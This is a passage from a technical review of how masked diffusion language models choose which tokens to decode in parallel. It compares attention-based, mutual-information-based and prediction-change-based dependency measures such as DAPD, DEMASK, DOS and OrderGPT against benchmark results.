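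On the trivia questions, DAPD needed 3.87 times fewer steps than one-at-a-time decoding, with almost the same accuracy. Answers to unrelated questions are nearly independent, so a good dependency estimate should help there. On HumanEval, DAPD needed 5.7 times fewer steps, but its score fell from 39.0 to 36.6. On GSM8K, it scored five percentage points below Fast-dLLM. On the number puzzles, whose cells strongly constrain one another, it scored below all three comparison methods.

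The large gain on MBPP has another cause. Fast-dLLM had to generate its answers in four blocks there, because without blocks it tends to end them too early. When Kim and colleagues suppressed the end-of-text marker instead, Fast-dLLM also scored 40.4, although it needed 153 steps.

### What the justification assumes

Kim and colleagues argue that if position i gives little attention to position j, knowing the token at j would hardly change the prediction at i. They justify this step by intuition and write it as an approximation. The model computes this attention while the token at j is still hidden, so the attention does not directly measure that token's effect. Information from j can also reach i through a third position in an earlier layer. *Weak Ties, Strong Signals* (2026), which uses attention to select weakly related tokens for detecting training data, states that its score does not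 directly measure conditional MI.

DAPD also ignores indirect dependence through other hidden positions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such dependence negligible in natural language, without measuring it. Requiring that no path connect the selected positions would leave very few to fill in together. Starting with highly connected positions reduces the problem. In the three-variable chain, DAPD would fill in B first, after which A and C are independent. In a chain of five, however, it can fill in the second and fourth positions together. Their mutual information is 0.07 nats if each link has a 20% copying error and 0.38 nats if the error is 5%.

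### Dependence in the data and in the model's predictions

A real model's predictions also contain errors of their own. Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, therefore use a formula from earlier work that splits the error of a parallel step in two. With q for the true probabilities and p for the model's, both given the visible text, the error is

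Σ KL(qᵢ, pᵢ) + KL(q_joint, Π qᵢ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. Each sum or product runs over the tokens filled in. The first term measures how wrong the model is about single tokens. The second term, Baule's error, depends only on the data.

Attention can therefore be compared with either the dependence in the data or the dependence in the model's own predictions. These can differ greatly, as in Sudoku. If a puzzle has only one solution, the clues determine every cell, so the conditional MI in the data between any two cells, given the clues, is zero. A model that has not solved the puzzle is still uncertain, and its predictions for different cells can depend strongly on one another. Attention could match this dependence perfectly even though the data contains no dependence between cells once the clues are given.

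The model's own dependence is useful for decoding because it shows which predictions may change as more tokens become visible. But a match between attention and this dependence does not show that the model has learned the dependencies in its training data. So far in this section, only the nine-symbol test has compared attention with dependencies in the data.

### Measuring dependence from predictions

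Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, define a dependency matrix by how much one prediction changes when another token becomes visible:

Dᵢⱼ = average over tokens at j of ½ Σ |p(token at i | visible text, token at j) − p(token at i | visible text)|

The sum runs over all possible tokens at i, and the average uses the model's probabilities for the token at j. For the two city names, revealing the first word changes the probability of each possible second word from 50% to either 100% or 0%, so D is 0.5. Like the Categorical Jacobian for proteins, D measures the combined effect of all routes through the model.

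Computing D exactly would take many runs of the model per step, so Ringel and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the model's internal vectors after a single run. Like attention, the network compares a query and a key for each pair, but the rows of its output need not sum to one.

Their decoder, DEMASK, starts with the leftmost hidden token, then adds tokens with more than 90% confidence as long as the sum of their dependencies stays below 0.04. If the true D is known and joint effects never exceed the sum of pairwise ones, the sum of dependencies also limits how far the step's probabilities can differ from those of filling one token at a time. The difference is then at most 0.04, using the same distance measure as D.

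In tests on randomly chosen groups of tokens, fewer than 6% of cases violated the second condition. The sums in Kim and colleagues' test violate it completely, because X₁ and X₂ together determine Y₁, but neither alone changes the prediction for it. D would be zero for all three pairs, so only the confidence requirement would stop DEMASK from filling in all three tokens at once.

On Dream, DEMASK was 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as filling in one token at a time. Accuracy rose on three of four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.6 points, and fell by 0.4 on the fourth. Ringel and colleagues did not compare D with attention.

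#### Pairwise mutual information

Wang, Sharma and Li (2026) estimate conditional MI instead in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*. They place every possible token at every position, one at a time, and record how much uncertainty remains at the other positions. This takes 730 runs of the model for an empty 9 × 9 Sudoku. It would take over 25 million for 256 tokens of text with a vocabulary of 100,000, so they too train a small network to predict the result from the model's internal vectors.

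In one puzzle, only two cells in the bottom row could still contain a 1, and the model's predictions for them shared 0.44 nats. Wang and colleagues call such values the model's belief about the dependency. Their decoder avoids filling in cells with high MI together. The table gives results for 1,000 difficult puzzles:

| Decoder | Average model runs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | 53.9 | 61.6% |
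| Using MI | 15.2 | 63.6% |
| Using single-cell uncertainty (EB-Sampler) | 15.3 | 61.0% |
| Using MI, faster setting | 9.7 | 56.2% |
| EB-Sampler, faster setting | 9.9 | 51.2% |

At about 15 runs, the lead over EB-Sampler is within the margin of error for 1,000 puzzles, but at about 10 runs it is five points, which is more convincing.

They also generated proteins with the 300-million-parameter model ESM-C and compared them with natural proteins. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups was 0.093 after 75 runs when the model filled in one amino acid at a time. It was 0.136 after 15 runs with the MI, and 0.185 after 19 runs when the model filled in four amino acids at a time without regard to dependence. Neither experiment included an attention-based decoder.

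### Attention against changes in predictions

Sahin and colleagues made the direct comparison on real text. They ran LLaDA and Dream on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, filling in eight tokens per step. At 500 points per model and benchmark, they took the position with the most confident prediction of the eight and recorded the final-layer attention it received from the other seven. They then revealed its token to the model and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at those seven positions.

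| Score compared with the change in predictions | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention, among the seven positions at one point | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Attention, all pairs together | 0.28 to 0.55 |
| Attention × uncertainty, all pairs together | 0.78 to 0.84 |

The second factor in the last row is one minus the model's confidence in the token before it became visible. Revealing a token changes little if the model already predicted it with high confidence, however much attention the token gets. But this factor is the same for all seven pairs at any one point, so it cannot improve their ranking, and the correlation within a point stays at 0.20 to 0.44. Uncertainty alone might therefore account for much of the rise to about 0.8. Attention is a weak guide to which positions a token affects.

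Sahin and colleagues compared attention with only part of the dependence in the model's predictions. Conditional mutual information is the KL divergence of the prediction after a token is revealed from the prediction before, averaged over all tokens that could appear at the revealed position. They revealed only the most likely token and measured the divergence in the opposite direction.

Their decoder uses attention to penalize candidates rather than exclude them. Each candidate's score starts at its confidence. For every token already selected, the decoder subtracts 40 times the candidate's attention to that token times the token's uncertainty, which is one minus its confidence. A candidate with 90% confidence that gives an attention weight of 0.02 to one selected token with 60% confidence therefore scores 0.90 − 40 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.58. Among settings that fill in at least four tokens per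 step, this raised accuracy by 9.1 points on LLaDA and 10.5 on Dream for the same number of model runs.

### What one-token rules miss

Any pairwise measure has to improve on what can be learned from the separate predictions for each token. Asadov and colleagues show that these predictions cannot determine the total correlation. For example, each coin has a 50% chance of heads both in a set of four independent coins and in a set of four that always shows exactly two heads, but the total correlation is zero for the first set and 1.4 bits for the second. The separate predictions only set an upper limit, which is the sum of the tokens' entropies minus the largest entropy.

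Asadov and colleagues estimated the total correlation of four adjacent hidden tokens in versions of LLaDA and Dream. In three of the four models, it averaged 1.7 to 1.8 bits when the text on both sides was visible and 4.9 to 5.5 bits when everything after the four tokens was also hidden. The best prediction from one-token information was typically off by 0.74 to 1.17 bits. Much of its accuracy came from the upper limit, because the actual total correlation tended to be about half that limit.

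One-token rules are therefore a strong baseline, as single-gene features were for gene regulation. To improve on them, attention would have to reduce the remaining error of about one bit. Asadov and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Their results also show that a model's predictions may not define a single dependence between tokens. Suppose the model fills in two bits. If it starts with the first, the second agrees with it 90% of the time, but if it starts with the second, they disagree 90% of the time, so no joint distribution fits both sets of predictions. Each order alone gives a dependence of 0.53 bits, yet choosing the order at random makes the bits independent. The predictions of the fourth model, an instruction-tuned version of Dream, were so inconsistent on prose that the estimate no longer measured the error from filling in tokens together.

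### Better decoding as evidence of agreement

A decoder that uses attention should make fewer errors if attention identifies dependent tokens, but it could also improve for other reasons. Kim and colleagues observed that confidence-based rules tend to fill in adjacent tokens. Attention is often strongest between neighbors, so avoiding pairs with high attention spreads out the selected positions. A rule that only kept positions apart might do as well. Replacing attention with a function of distance, while leaving the rest of the decoder unchanged, would test this.

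Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a case in which position explained the gain. They examined the decoder from Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026), *DOS*, which fills in the hidden token that gives the most attention to visible tokens. The idea is to wait until the tokens it depends on are available. The table gives accuracy on LLaDA when every method fills in one token at a time:

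| Decoding rule | GSM8K | Sudoku cells |
|---|---|---|
| DOS, first-layer attention | 77.0% | 21.7% |
| Left to right | 77.0% | 21.7% |
| Highest confidence | 63.8% | 39.6% |
| DAPD's order | 65.1% | 34.6% |

With first-layer attention, DOS was almost identical to writing from left to right. Attention in that layer tends to decline with distance, so the hidden token next to the visible text usually scores highest. On Sudoku, the order stayed close to left to right even with attention from late layers, although each cell depends on its row, column and box. Berrayana and colleagues conclude that such decoders should not rely on attention.

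They also checked the choices directly on 100 puzzles with Dream. After each choice, they revealed the correct value of every other hidden cell, one at a time. For 40.5% of the cells that DOS filled in, revealing at least one of these values would have changed the model's answer, compared with 23.9% for a rule that picks the cell with the largest gap between its two most likely digits. So DOS, the attention-based rule, more often filled in a cell before the information it needed was available. This evidence concerns total attention to visible tokens, and the test of DAPD covers only the order in which it fills in tokens, not its choice of which tokens to fill in together.

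### OrderGPT: attention averaged into a dependency graph

Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026), in *OrderGPT*, use attention to find one good order for a whole dataset. Their model is a GPT that learns to predict tokens one at a time in random orders, a task closely related to masked diffusion. They average its attention over many examples and orders into a matrix A, counting the attention from i to j only when j is already visible. The dependency graph is then

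Wᵢⱼ = √(Aᵢⱼ Aⱼᵢ).

The geometric mean of the two weights favors pairs that attend to each other. Weights of 0.16 and 0.01 give 0.04, whereas the ordinary average in DAPD gives 0.085. OrderGPT then assigns each position a coordinate z on a line. It chooses the coordinates that minimize Σ Wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² while keeping the overall spread fixed, so strongly linked positions end up close together. Sorting the coordinates gives an order, and A determines which end comes first. A small network learns to reproduce these coordinates, and the model gradually switches to the resulting order during training.

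Before training, Yang and colleagues renumbered the text positions at random, so adjacent words no longer had adjacent numbers. The learned order still matched the original word order almost perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.997. Because the numbering didn't show which words were neighbors, this pattern in the attention must have come from the text. This is evidence that attention matches the general decline of dependence with distance in the data, but it does not test particular pairs of words.

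Better predictions are again mixed evidence that attention reflects statistical dependencies in the data. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 55.6 with random orders to 39.2 with the learned order. An arbitrary fixed order with the same training schedule reached 51.8, so about three quarters of the gain came from the order derived from attention. But on a table of census records, where the columns have no natural order, an arbitrary fixed order achieved 93% of the improvement in prediction loss.
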